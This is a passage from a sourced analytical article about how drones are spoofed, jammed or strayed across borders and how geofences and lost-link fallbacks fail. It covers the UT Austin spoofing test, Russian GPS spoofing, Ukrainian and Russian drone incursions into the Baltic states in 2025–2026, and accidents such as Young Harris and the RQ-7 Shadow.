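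The drone industry's association, AUVSI, disputed how much the test proved. In a statement for the House hearing, it argued that spoofing was feasible against a drone hovering close to the ground with minimal safeguards, but much harder in real conditions, where an attacker would have to locate and track the target. It also noted that the Texas team had needed four years to develop its software. These objections were fair in 2012. The team itself thought that building such a device was beyond the average hacker, though it expected advances in software-based radio to lower the barrier. A decade later, *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* (Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2022) tested popular consumer drones from DJI and Autel in a closed chamber, and still treated complete control without a crash as a challenge to overcome.

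### The captured RQ-170

The Texas team had in mind an incident from December 2011, when Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone with only minor damage to its underside. An Iranian engineer said in an interview that Iran had jammed the drone's link to its operators, which made it head for its base in Afghanistan by GPS. He said Iran had then supplied false coordinates so that the drone landed in Iran instead.

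Shepard and colleagues called this account "highly questionable" because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals, which are extremely hard to counterfeit. Some experts suggested that if the drone was programmed to fall back on civilian GPS when it lost the military signals, jamming them might have been enough to expose it to spoofing. No public evidence shows that the RQ-170 had such a fallback. UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* describes the loss as underscoring the fear of spoofing without proving it.

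The incident is therefore poor evidence that spoofing has captured a military drone. The conjecture about the fallback is still useful to designers, because a drone that switches from a protected signal to an unprotected one under jamming is only as secure as the unprotected signal.

### False airports around the Kremlin

In 2016, people in central Moscow began to report that their phones placed them at an airport. The most thorough public investigation of such false positions is *Above Us Only Stars* (2019), by C4ADS, an American non-profit that analyses data on conflict and security. It examined the positions that ships broadcast to avoid collisions, looking for vessels at sea that reported being at a civilian airport. Between February 2016 and November 2018 it found 9,883 such instances in and around Russia and Crimea, affecting 1,311 ships. In one well-known case in June 2017, the navigation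 system of the merchant ship *Atria* placed it in the middle of Gelendzhik Airport, about 20 km away.

Several of the events coincided with visits by Vladimir Putin. C4ADS found false positions near the Kerch Bridge on only two days, one in September 2016 and one in May 2018, and Putin was at the bridge on both. On the day in May 2018, at least 24 anchored ships reported positions at an airport more than 65 km away.

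The false positions may have been at airports because many consumer drones contain keep-out fences around them, which could be triggered wrongly and ground the drone. The Moscow Times' *The Kremlin Eats GPS for Breakfast* reported that if a fenced drone from the Chinese manufacturer DJI suddenly appeared to be approaching Moscow's Vnukovo airport, it would either land and not take off again, or stop at the boundary. On this theory, Russian security services were using the manufacturer's safety feature as a defence against drones.

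C4ADS considers this explanation likely, and Inside GNSS's *New Report Details GNSS Spoofing Including Denial-of-Service Attacks* describes it as widely suggested. But the evidence is circumstantial. The man who measured the interference around the Kremlin for the Moscow Times article did not fly a drone there. C4ADS searched only for ships that appeared at airports, so its ship data can't show whether the transmitters also simulated other places. Some independent evidence supports the explanation, including data from the fitness app Strava that show people in central Moscow suddenly jumping to the runways at Vnukovo and Sheremetyevo. *Observations of Spoofing* (2026), a Stanford study, notes that aircraft over the eastern Mediterranean also receive false positions at the airports of Beirut or Cairo.

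If the theory is correct, the method works best against drones that still have the manufacturer's fence in place. A home-built drone without an airport database would still lose its true position but would have no fence to trigger.

The method also affects everyone nearby. In at least 7,910 of the instances, the ship was outside Russian territorial waters, and Russian-flagged ships were among those most affected. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Russia Is Spoofing GPS to Protect Putin* quotes Humphreys, who contributed to the investigation, on another drawback: anyone who maps the interference has "a Putin detector".

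### Moving false positions

A fixed position at an airport is easy to recognise as false. More recent transmitters also simulate movement, most often in circles. In *Analyzing the Effects of Detected GNSS Spoofing Patterns on an Aircraft*, Romano, Lo and colleagues (2026) fed such patterns into a flight simulator to test their effect on an autonomous aircraft. They varied whether the aircraft took its horizontal position, velocity, altitude or heading (the direction it pointed) from the false signals.

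Some of the simulated aircraft crashed, mostly because they stalled. Every aircraft that crashed derived its heading from satellite positions. Aircraft with an independent source of heading never crashed, whatever other data was false. The direction and distance of the false position from the aircraft affected how soon it crashed, but not whether it crashed. With the same circle and the same dependence on satellites, the time to crash ranged from 56 to 207 seconds.

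The result applies only loosely to small drones. The Stanford team used a model of an F-16 fighter and scaled up the observed patterns to suit its speed. The simulated sensors had no errors and were not checked against each other, and the signals were either entirely genuine or entirely false. Multirotor drones have no wings to stall, and many take their heading from a compass. The finding about independent heading remains plausible for fixed-wing drones, but it concerns crashes, and an aircraft that keeps flying on a false position can still leave its permitted area.

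### How common interference is

Airlines have the best figures on GPS loss. IATA collects data that aircraft record automatically, from more than 300 operators. In 2021, these aircraft lost GPS 28.1 times per 1,000 flights. The rate rose to 39.9 in 2023 and 56.1 in 2024, then levelled off at a provisional 57.1 in 2025. Some receivers took more than 30 minutes to recover. IATA considers military forces the most significant source of deliberate interference with civil aviation.

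These figures count lost signals, so they don't reliably capture spoofing, which IATA was still developing a way to measure. According to Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026), pilots' and operators' reports of jamming increased by 67% between 2023 and 2025 and their reports of spoofing by 193%, while recorded signal losses per flight rose by 43%. Reports may have increased partly because crews have learned to recognise interference. FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference* cites a US Federal Aviation Administration figure of 900 spoofing reports a day worldwide in June 2025.

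The trend also depends on the measure. Romano and colleagues found that spoofing affected a smaller share of flight time in 2025 than in 2024, possibly because it decreased around Israel, but that there were more spoofing events, in more countries. In 2026, interference was still spreading. IATA and ALTA's *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* (2026) reports a significant increase in signal loss over Mexico, Panama, Colombia, Venezuela and the Caribbean since September 2025. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in April that more than 700 flights over the Gulf had experienced suspected spoofing by March.

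These rates do not apply directly to drones. A ground transmitter generally affects only receivers in its line of sight, and an airliner at 10 km is in sight of far more ground than a drone at 100 m, where hills and buildings give some shelter. But a drone that works near a military site or a front line may face interference on every flight. Airline crews also have alternatives, such as ground radio beacons and directions from air traffic control, which small drones usually lack.

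### How far a hidden error can grow

*Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khazraei, Meng and Pajic, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, there is no limit to the error that unnoticed spoofing can cause for a single drone. Under those conditions, a designer cannot allow for such spoofing by adding a maximum error to the fence's margin.

They define stealth by comparing two probabilities. One is the chance that a detector raises an alarm during an attack, p_TD, and the other is the chance that it raises a false alarm in normal flight, p_FA. An attack is stealthy to within ε if, for every possible detector,

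p_TD − p_FA ≤ ε

For example, if ε is 0.01 and a detector gives a false alarm once in 1,000 trials, it will catch at most 11 attacks in 1,000. The definition is demanding because it covers detectors that nobody has invented yet.

The theorem states that for any distance α, however large, an attacker can eventually push the drone at least α away from its normal path while remaining stealthy. It assumes that:

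- the drone is a quadcopter whose only sensors are GPS and inertial sensors,
- the attacker can already alter the GPS data, but nothing else,
- the drone and its controller are "incrementally exponentially stable".

The last condition means that if two copies of the drone start in slightly different states and then experience the same wind, noise and commands, the difference between them shrinks exponentially, to at most κ·d·λ⁻ᵗ after t time steps, where d is the initial difference and κ and λ are constants greater than 1. Engineers normally want this property because it lets a drone recover from a gust. Here it also helps the attacker, because the total evidence available to a detector stays below a fixed limit however long the attack lasts, while the displacement keeps growing. The attacker doesn't need to know how the drone's software works.

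In the team's simulation, a drone flew around a square with 100 m sides and finished 10 m from its intended endpoint. Over 5,000 runs, two standard detectors raised alarms about as often with the attack as without it. The geofence margin examples already allow for an error of at least 10 m, so the simulation illustrates that the attack can evade detection much better than it illustrates that the attack could push a drone an unlimited distance off course.

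In practice, the attacker is limited mainly by time, because a stealthier attack has to proceed more slowly. The Texas helicopter could fly for only about 20 minutes, and a short flight limits how far a slow error can build up. The theorem also assumes that the attacker already controls the GPS data, so it does not rule out detecting the takeover itself. It does not cover a drone with a camera or another independent source of position.

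### What the defences can do

A drone that detects a false satellite position still does not know its true one. Once it rejects the false position, it is in the same situation as a jammed drone and has to rely on another sensor or a fail-safe. The main defences differ in whether they can also work out where the drone is.

| Defence | Can detect | Can miss | Gives the true position? |
|---|---|---|---|
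| Inertial sensors | Sudden jumps | Slow drift | For a short time |
| Directional antennas | Signals from implausible directions | Interference from more directions than the antenna can separate | Only if genuine signals remain usable |
| Galileo message authentication | False or altered navigation data | False distance measurements | No |
| Encrypted military signals | Signals made without the key | Nothing forged, if the keys are current | Yes, unless jammed |
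| Camera or terrain matching | Disagreement with the ground below | Errors smaller than its own accuracy | Yes, where the ground is recognisable |

**Inertial sensors** need no outside signal, so radio jamming does not affect them. The drone adds up its measured accelerations to estimate how far it has moved, but small measurement errors accumulate. A constant error b in acceleration produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. With an error of 0.01 m/s², roughly a thousandth of gravity, the position is wrong by 18 m after one minute and by 1,800 m after ten.

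A comparison between inertial sensors and GPS therefore has to tolerate some disagreement. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) notes that such detectors respond well to abrupt changes but raise no alarm for a long time when the error grows slowly. Humphreys estimated in 2012 that the better sensors in a larger aircraft might cut the false acceleration that goes undetected to a fifth of that in a small drone, provided that the software checks for it. Navigation systems also use GPS to correct the drift of the inertial sensors, so a slowly changing false position can corrupt the inertial reference that should expose it.

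**Directional antenna arrays** can detect a single spoofer because its signals all come from one place, while genuine signals come from satellites spread across the sky. Some arrays can also reduce their sensitivity towards the source of interference, which helps against jamming. The obstacle is their size, and Sharifi and colleagues judge arrays that suppress jammers unsuitable for small drones. A receiver without an array can look for distortions in the signal, but reflections from buildings cause similar distortions, so a sensitive detector produces false alarms in cities.

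**Signal authentication** gives civil users some proof of a signal's origin, which GPS lacks. In 2012, Humphreys recommended adding it to civil GPS. Europe's Galileo declared its own service, OSNMA, operational on July 24, 2025. Galileo satellites digitally sign their navigation data, and a compatible receiver uses a public key to check that the data came from Galileo and are unaltered.

The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) says the service does not prevent spoofing or protect against jamming. It lets a receiver identify data that fail the authentication check. The signature covers only the message, which tells the receiver where the satellite is. The receiver gets its distance from the satellite by timing the signal, and a genuine message doesn't prove that the timing is right. A second Galileo service will authenticate the signal used for that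 measurement, but its critical parts were still completing qualification, according to the Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*.

So far, lorries have benefited more from OSNMA than drones have. Since December 2025, every newly registered lorry and bus in the EU has needed a tachograph (a device that records driving times) that supports it. The service centre lists drone navigation among the uses that are still emerging. It also plans to provide authentication for GPS data, which would help the many receivers that use both GPS and Galileo.

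Encrypted military signals prevent forgery more thoroughly, because no one can generate them without the key. According to AUVSI's statement, the US Department of Defense has required receivers with this protection in newly acquired drones since October 2006. Encryption does not prevent jamming, and C4ADS warns that a military receiver becomes vulnerable to spoofing if someone forgets to load the current key. Civilian operators generally have no access to these signals.

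**Cameras and terrain sensors** can help a drone navigate without satellites. A camera that only tracks how the ground moves beneath the drone accumulates errors, as inertial sensors do. To avoid this drift, the drone has to match what it observes against a stored map of landmarks or ground height. Cameras can fail in darkness, fog or snow, and open water has few features to match. In his House testimony, Humphreys cited Google's self-driving car as a model because it constantly compared GPS with laser, radar and optical sensors.

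Even a rough match between camera images and a map can restore a limit on the position error a spoofer can hide. Suppose that genuine GPS is accurate to 10 m and the camera's estimate to 30 m. In normal flight the two positions differ by at most 40 m, so the drone can treat any larger difference as a fault. To avoid detection, a spoofer must keep the false position within 40 m of the camera's estimate, which is itself within 30 m of the truth, so the hidden error is at most 70 m. Using 70 m instead of 10 m as the position error in the geofence formula increases the margin for a drone flying at 20 m/s from 80 m to 140 m. A 140 m margin is too large for many sites, and the 70 m limit holds only where the camera can recognise the ground.

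## Military drones that crossed borders in 2025 and 2026

Ukraine's long-range attacks on Russia have unintentionally tested how well drones stay out of places they are not meant to enter. Several targets are oil ports on Russia's Baltic coast, close to Estonia and Finland. In early December 2026, Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, said Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace 39 times, on 12 days. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026), which relays his account from the public broadcaster ERR, adds that six fell on Estonian territory. Ukraine had used thousands of drones against Russian targets near Estonia in the same period.

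Herem described where the drones went but not what software they carried. His figures are therefore evidence of how well drones keep to a planned route in a war, and only indirect evidence about geofences.

### Drones that probably strayed

On March 25, a drone struck the chimney of the Auvere power plant, about 2 km from the Russian border. It injured no one and the plant kept running. Two more drones fell in Estonia on March 31. In August, wreckage turned up near the village of Aakre, and the authorities still do not know when that drone arrived. Ukraine has told Estonia that it did not deliberately route drones through Estonian airspace, and Herem said the surviving parts held no evidence that it had.

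Seven drones fell in Latvia between Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and June 2026, and NATO jets shot down another, according to BB.LV's *How many drones have entered Latvia since the beginning of the war* (2026). Two of the seven crashed on May 7, and a third drone crossed the country and left that day, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* (2026). One of the two that crashed exploded at an oil storage site in Rēzekne and damaged four empty tanks. The Latvian armed forces warn against assuming that every drone is Ukrainian, and determine each drone's origin separately.

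Drones crashed in Lithuania in March and May 2026. The defence minister took nearly a week to confirm that the May drone was Ukrainian, according to *Drones in the sky, lessons on the ground* (2026) by LRT, the Lithuanian public broadcaster. Two drones fell near Kouvola, Finland, on March 29. The Finnish Air Force identified one as a Ukrainian AN-196, and the authorities destroyed an unexploded warhead in a controlled detonation. Ukraine apologised, but said it had sent no drones towards Finland and that Russian interference was the probable cause.

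Adding up the national figures would give a misleading total, because the Latvian count covers more than four years and the Estonian one less than nine months. Some drones also crossed several countries and may be counted in each.

### Drones that may have been sent

Russian drones are a separate case because Russia might have sent some of them across a border on purpose. Starting on the night of September 9, 2025, more than 30 unarmed drones entered Poland over about seven hours. One house was damaged. Poland invoked Article 4 of the NATO treaty, under which members consult when one of them considers itself threatened.

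The motive is still unknown. The large number of drones suggests intent but does not rule out an accident, because interference with satellite navigation can divert many drones at once. The lack of warheads is consistent with either a test of Polish defences or decoys that had strayed off course.

In May 2026, a Russian drone crashed into a residential building in Galați, a Romanian city near the Ukrainian border, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO shot down drone over Latvia. Russia’s electronic warfare sent it there* (2026). The crash does not show whether anyone had aimed the drone at Romania.

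After studying sensor data and consulting Ukrainian partners, Latvia's armed forces concluded that a drone that crossed the east of the country on November 1 was most likely a Russian Geran attack drone. nra.lv's *NBS atklāj, kādu valstu droni "viesojās" Latvijā* (2026) reports that the armed forces could not tell whether it carried explosives. Two nights later, another drone entered Latvia. It looked like those Ukraine uses, but the armed forces could not confirm its type or origin.

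Confirming that a drone was a Ukrainian model would not prove who launched it. After the May 7 crashes, Latvian officials did not rule out that Russia had captured Ukrainian drones and used them as a provocation.

### Why the drones left their routes

Herem listed human or technical errors in setting routes and the effects of Russian air defences as possible causes. Those defences can interfere with a drone electronically, for example by spoofing its position, or damage it physically.

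Electronic interference is the explanation officials give most often. The Latvian armed forces blamed it for the drones that NATO jets shot down on June 8 and August 14 (Latvian Ministry of Defence, *Allied fighters shoot down foreign drone in Latvian airspace*, 2026; *Foreign drone shot down by allied fighter jets in Latvian airspace*, 2026). Each statement came out on the day of the shoot-down, without supporting data. Latvia usually withholds flight routes and technical details for security reasons, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

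The explanation is still plausible. The Texas experiments showed that false signals can push a drone off course, and Russia has an obvious reason to interfere with drones near its ports. But Ukraine and the Baltic governments also have a political reason to prefer it, since it puts the blame on Russia.

Some people suggest that Russia diverts drones into NATO countries deliberately. The Lithuanian military specialist Vaidotas Malinionis believes it does so to create insecurity and put pressure on its neighbours. Diverting drones across a border would not require the precise control that the Texas team found difficult. But the same jamming would also protect a port, so a diverted drone is little evidence of Russia's motive.

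**Physical damage** could have a similar result. A nearby explosion might break a drone's antenna or bend a control surface while leaving the engine running. Investigators might find such damage in the wreckage, but the crash can hide it.

A drone with a **route error** would fly accurately to the wrong place and show no trace of interference. The best evidence of the error would be a recovered flight plan. If operators had copied the same mistake into several drones, the drones would stray together, much as they would under jamming.

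Russian officials have suggested a fourth possibility, that the Baltic states let Ukraine use their airspace. The three governments reject this. Herem pointed out that most of the drones stayed in Estonian airspace for only minutes. This is weak evidence, because a drone that deliberately cut across a corner of the country would also leave within minutes. The small number of entries compared with thousands of drones is better evidence, because it suggests that Estonia was not a regular route.

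### The drone of November 11

The longest reported flight of this kind began during a large Ukrainian attack on northwestern Russia. At about 1:20 a.m., the Lithuanian military detected a drone coming from Belarus. It entered Lithuania, briefly crossed into Poland, turned back and passed near Kaunas, Lithuania's second-largest city, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026). It then flew north across Latvia and on towards Estonia before sensors lost it. Estonia says the drone entered its territory near the village of Krabi.

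A Lithuanian military official said the drone might have been disrupted during the attack on Russia. Three weeks later, Herem said there was still no confirmed explanation.

Latvia was still tracking the drone at about 3 a.m., so its engine and basic flight controls had worked for more than an hour and a half after the first detection. A navigation fault therefore seems more likely than a general breakdown. But such a fault could have come from jamming, spoofing, a damaged antenna or a badly programmed route.

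The counts for that night also differ. Sytas and Golubkova (2026), in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, reported at least four drones in Baltic airspace. Latvia counted three in its own airspace, and two of them stayed for only one or two minutes.

### What 39 entries among thousands can show

Herem's figures are too imprecise to give a failure rate, because the exact number of drones Ukraine launched at targets near Estonia is not public. "Thousands" could mean 2,000, which would make 39 entries about 20 per 1,000 launches, or 10,000, which would make them about 4 per 1,000.

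The number of entries is also a minimum, because Estonian radars detect objects below 100 m only intermittently. The wreckage near Aakre shows that a drone can arrive without anyone recording it. Lithuania's radars missed the drone that crashed there in May, and neither the army nor the border guards had detected the one in March, as Euromaidan Press' *Defense minister* reports. A low-flying drone that crosses a corner of the country and leaves may never be counted, since there is no wreckage to find.

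The count also leaves out any drone that strayed without entering Estonia, such as one that drifted into Latvia, Finland or Belarus, or crashed in a Russian forest. The share of drones that went off course is therefore higher than the share that reached Estonia, possibly much higher.

The rate of border crossings also depends on which drones are counted. *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* (Myronyshena, 2026) reports that Estonia detected around a dozen drones near its border on September 1. One headed for the city of Narva but turned back, and about half an hour later another entered the southeast of the country. That is roughly one entry per dozen drones near the border, a much higher rate than for all launches. One night is too little to establish a typical rate, but it illustrates how counting flights far from the border can make the overall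 rate look reassuringly low.

Estonia's 39 entries are also hard to compare with civil standards. If Ukraine made 5,000 flights of six hours each, they would amount to 1.3 entries per 1,000 flight hours, close to the European limit for low containment of one exit per 1,000 hours. But that limit covers every exit from the permitted volume, in any direction, whereas Estonia counts only the drones it detected in its own airspace.

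Finally, the 39 entries were not independent. They fell on only 12 days, partly because Ukraine attacks in waves and perhaps because one source of interference affected several drones. Statistically, they may be closer to 12 separate events, so treating each drone as an independent trial would make the calculated rate look more precise than it is.

### Whether tighter limits would help

Drones were still entering Estonia on November 27, eight months after the strike on Auvere, so any changes Ukraine had made to its routes or software had not ended the incursions. It is harder to judge whether those changes made incursions rarer, because a quiet month could result from better limits, fewer launches or different targets.

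A boundary stored in the drone would catch some route errors before take-off or in flight, but spoofing could defeat it, as it could any geofence that relies on satellite navigation. A drone with a warhead would also need a safe response to crossing the boundary, which rules out landing in a neighbouring country.

Moving the route further from the border helps against more of the possible causes, because a damaged or misdirected drone then has further to fly before it reaches another country. But the margin has to be large, since a drone flying at 180 km/h would cross the 2 km between the border and the Auvere plant in 40 seconds. A drone that can fly on for more than an hour and a half, like the one on November 11, can cross any practical margin.

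A self-destruct function could limit how far such a drone travels. It may prevent a crash in a town if it activates while the drone is still over open water, but activating it over the town may cause the same harm as a crash.

### Interception

If a drone leaves its route and its own limits do not stop it, the last option is to shoot it down. This takes much the same steps as sending a stop command. Someone has to detect the drone, identify it, decide to fire, hit it and confirm the result.

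NATO jets have shot down several of these drones. On May 19, a Romanian fighter shot one down over Estonia, the first time a NATO jet had done so in Baltic airspace, according to LRT's *NATO fighter jet stationed in Lithuania shoots down drone in Estonia* (2026). Herem counts it among the six drones that fell in Estonia. French jets shot down the drone over Latvia on June 8.

The day after the success in Estonia, Portuguese jets and Lithuanian helicopters pursued a drone over Lithuania but failed to stop it. The drone had wandered between Latvia and Belarus before entering the country. Romanian jets based in Lithuania could not take off because of the weather. The drone disappeared from radar, and a search found nothing, so the authorities could not tell whether it had crashed or left.

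Identification can also take too long. Under the rules that applied over Latvia in May, jets could engage a target only after a pilot had identified it by sight. Latvia also uses interceptor drones, which can approach a target for a closer view. *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (Cole, 2026) reported that on November 27 one of these drones returned to its launch site without establishing where the intruder came from.

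On November 11, the jets found the drone near Kaunas but held their fire because it was over a city. They later tried twice to destroy it and failed. One missile missed and its remains landed in Biržai district in northern Lithuania, which shows that an interception can itself endanger the area it is meant to protect.

Latvia's defence minister said on November 9 that the armed forces had reviewed their procedures and shortened the chain of decisions to speed up their response, after failing to shoot down a drone the week before, according to nra.lv's *Melnis atklāj, kāpēc neizdevās notriekt Latvijā ielidojušo dronu* (2026). Less than two days later, the drone from Lithuania crossed the country. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Naktī uz 11. novembri Latvijas gaisa telpā ielidojuši trīs bezpilota lidaparāti* explains that conditions were not suitable for destroying it, partly because of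 the risk to civilians. The interceptor drones were all on the eastern border, and this drone came from the south.

Interceptors also need limits. On November 1, the suspected Russian drone left Latvia before the interceptor reached it. Three minutes later, the armed forces triggered the interceptor's self-destruct, and residents heard the explosion. The command worked, but there were no reports of anyone interfering with it.

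Better coverage will take years and many people. LRT (2026) reported in March that Lithuania expects drone-detecting radars to arrive between 2026 and 2028 and a fully integrated system by 2030. Lithuania also wants interceptors that launch automatically but leave the final decision to a soldier. Herem estimated that keeping Estonia's existing means of destroying drones ready around the clock would require more than 1,000 people in peacetime.

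These plans also have to cover several drones arriving at once. When more than 30 drones entered Poland, allied forces shot down at most four, though they may not have tried to hit every one.

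## What a drone does when it loses contact

An operator who can still reach a stray drone can turn it around or land it. Once the link is gone, the drone follows a fallback that someone chose before take-off. An attacker can jam the link, so the choice of fallback also determines what the attacker can make the drone do.

### How a drone detects a lost link

Most small drones receive commands by radio in bands they share with Wi-Fi and other consumer devices. A drone can detect a broken link only by the absence of messages, so the controller transmits at regular intervals, even when the pilot isn't touching the sticks. Each message resets a timer on the drone. If the timer reaches a set limit (the timeout), the software treats the link as lost and starts the fallback.

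A short timeout causes false alarms, but a long one lets the drone fly farther without control. Suppose the controller sends one message per second and interference destroys 5% of them at random. A timeout after three missing messages in a row would trigger about once every 2.3 hours, and one after five about once every 940 hours. But a drone flying at 20 m/s would cover 100 m during the five-second timeout. Real losses also come in clusters, because a hill or building blocks many messages in a row, so false alarms would be more common than in this example.

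The link between a drone and its operator can fail in only one direction. If only the path from the drone to the ground fails, the drone still receives messages, so nothing triggers its fallback, but the operator receives nothing from it. An American MQ-1 Predator lost this return link on a mission in May 2009 and never came back to base. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) presumes it crashed, but four months later searchers had not found a crash site.

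A timeout also doesn't identify the cause, because a hill, a flat controller battery and a jammer all produce the same silence. Even investigators can't always determine the cause. Air Combat Command's *MQ-1B ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION RELEASED* attributes a Predator crash in September 2017 to a lost link that the crew could not restore, for unknown reasons. Sharifi and colleagues consider software that recognises jamming from the radio signal promising, but limited by the computing power of small drones. They also describe jammers that imitate genuine messages. A timer is useful against these jammers only if the drone ignores unauthenticated messages.

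### Five fallbacks

| Fallback | What it needs | What happens if someone is jamming the link |
|---|---|---|
| Hover, or circle if fixed-wing | A position estimate and enough battery or fuel | The drone may stay within the jammer's range until its battery runs low |
| Land at once | Clear ground below | The jammer influences where the drone lands, and someone may take it |
| Return home | A correct position, a clear route and a usable home point | The mission ends, but the link may recover on the way |
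| Continue the mission | Navigation that works without the operator | The mission goes on, but no one can recall the drone |
| End the flight | A working power cut-off or parachute | The jammer can bring the drone down |

According to Sharifi and colleagues, the autopilot's settings determine whether a small drone that loses contact hovers, returns or lands, and modest interference has forced commercial multirotors into these fallbacks in demonstrations. Designers can also combine the fallbacks, for example by making a drone hover briefly and then return, but land wherever it is if the battery runs low.

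Several fallbacks become less reliable if the attacker also jams satellite navigation. A hovering multirotor can still stay level, but without another way to measure its movement it drifts, and a 5 m/s wind could carry it up to 300 m in a minute. A drone trying to return home may have no position to navigate from, or a false one. In Iran's unproven account, it captured the RQ-170 by jamming the control link and giving the drone a false position.

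A fault can also make a drone behave in a way that no one chose. The drone at Goodwood, for example, kept its last throttle setting.

### Young Harris

An accident in the US state of Georgia shows how a fallback and a geofence can block each other. On May 6, 2021, a pilot in Young Harris was demonstrating a DJI Matrice 300 with a camera and a spotlight to the local sheriff's office. He was flying next to a prison, and DJI's software has a no-fly zone around it. A buffer about 66 feet (20 m) wide surrounds the zone to allow for errors in position and control, and a drone that approaches the buffer slows down and stops at its edge. The pilot did not know about the zone, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2022).

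Before take-off, the pilot set the home point inside the buffer. About seven minutes into the flight, at 393 feet, the drone did not seem to respond to his controls, so he started return-to-home himself. The drone flew back and stopped at the edge of the buffer, 56 feet short of the home point and about 7 feet above the ground, over a parked vehicle.

The geofence kept the drone from reaching its home point, and it could not land automatically because of the vehicles below. The pilot couldn't steer it to a clear spot because manual control does not work in return-to-home mode. He switched the mode off four times, which would have restored manual control, but each time he switched it back on within seconds.

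The pilot then took hold of the landing gear and tried to pull the drone away from the vehicles, but it held its position. He handed the controller to a member of the audience, who tried several times to shut down the motors. When the pilot tried to remove the batteries, a propeller struck his right hand several times and damaged tendons and nerves. He held on for several minutes until the batteries ran out.

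The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's decision to hold the drone's landing gear while it was in flight, and that his inadequate planning and lack of airspace awareness contributed. The board noted that he could have left return-to-home mode and landed manually, and that he should have found out about the zone beforehand. He had about 1,500 hours in all aircraft, including 90 in this model.

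This finding explains the injury better than the deadlock that came before it. The software had accepted a home point that its own fence would not let the drone reach. A simple check before take-off, testing whether the home point lay inside the stored boundary, could have caught this. The pilot's commands were still getting through, so he could switch the mode off. If the link had really failed, no one could have done so, and the drone would probably have hovered over the vehicle until its low battery triggered a landing.

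### Military aircraft that did not return

Larger and more expensive drones have also failed to follow their fallbacks. On August 2, 2010, US Navy controllers lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes after it took off from Patuxent River in Maryland. It should have returned to base, but it flew about 32 km in the wrong direction and entered restricted airspace around Washington (FlightGlobal, 2010). CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* adds that it was about 40 miles from the city and out of contact for about 20 minutes. The operators regained control by switching to another ground station. The Navy blamed a software anomaly, restricted flights and developed a correction.

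The Navy pointed out that this type of helicopter had flown more than 1,000 hours without a similar incident. But hours flown with a working link don't test how the helicopter behaves when it loses contact. If the helicopters had lost contact once every 50 hours, 1,000 hours would have tested the fallback 20 times. Even if it had worked all 20 times, its true failure rate could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

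When the crew of an armed MQ-9 Reaper lost control of it over Afghanistan on September 13, 2009, the last safeguard was another aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* states that a manned aircraft brought the drone down when it stayed on a course out of the country. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), which relies on a New York Times report about leaked Pentagon documents, reports that an F-15E fighter hit the Reaper's engine with a missile before it could enter Tajikistan, and that the controllers regained contact at the last minute and steered it into a remote mountainside. Neither account explains why the Reaper had not turned back by itself.

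An RQ-7 Shadow, an unarmed US Army surveillance drone, lost contact with its crew soon after launch at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, on January 31, 2017. The software should have made it return to the launch site or circle while it tried to reconnect, according to The Register's *US military drone goes AWOL* (2017). Instead, it flew about 630 miles with no one controlling it and crashed into a tree near Denver, the military newspaper Stars and Stripes reported. The range usually given for the Shadow, 77 miles, was only the reach of its radio link, and the aircraft could stay in the air for about nine hours.

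Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, told the newspaper that the Shadow had probably kept flying in whatever direction it was last pointing. This can't be the whole explanation, because radar showed it flying east into New Mexico and then turning sharply north. The Army was still investigating and had not published a cause.

The Army took the loss of contact as a sign that the flight was over. It searched the area around the base, found nothing and concluded that the drone had probably disintegrated nearby. A hiker found it in Colorado nine days after the launch, and civilian radar data later showed that it had flown for more than five hours.

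No hostile interference was reported in any of these three cases, so they are evidence that fallbacks can fail without an attacker. They can't show how often fallbacks fail.

### Boats that stopped

Stopping the engine can be unsafe at sea, even though a boat can't fall out of the sky. In May 2025, when the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats, boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal passage reproduced in the Law in Action blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The idle boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews spent the night towing them to shore. The boats used software from the defence company Anduril. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if no one corrected the configuration.

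The number of boats affected is not entirely clear. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises the same investigation, reports more than a dozen. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril replied that the failures reported in the press were a "tiny fraction" of its thousands of tests.

In a separate test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled, and while officials were working on the software, another rammed it and vaulted over its deck. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, quotes an unnamed source who blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software added to them.

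The reports do not mention jamming or a lost radio link in either test, so the tests are not examples of a lost-link fallback. They are still relevant because a jammer could also stop boats designed to idle when they lose contact, and a stationary boat is safe only if everything around it can avoid it.

### Resisting jamming or remaining stoppable

When a drone loses contact, its operator may want it to continue or may be trying to call it back. The drone receives nothing in either case, so it has to respond the same way. If it is set to stop, anyone with a jammer can stop it, and if it is set to continue, anyone with a jammer can prevent the operator from recalling it. Better software can't remove this problem, because the drone still wouldn't receive the operator's instructions.

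The better choice depends on what each mistake would cost. Let q be the probability that the operator would want the drone to stop during the silence, H the harm if it continues when it should have stopped, and L the loss if it stops when it should have continued. Stopping is better when

q × H > (1 − q) × L

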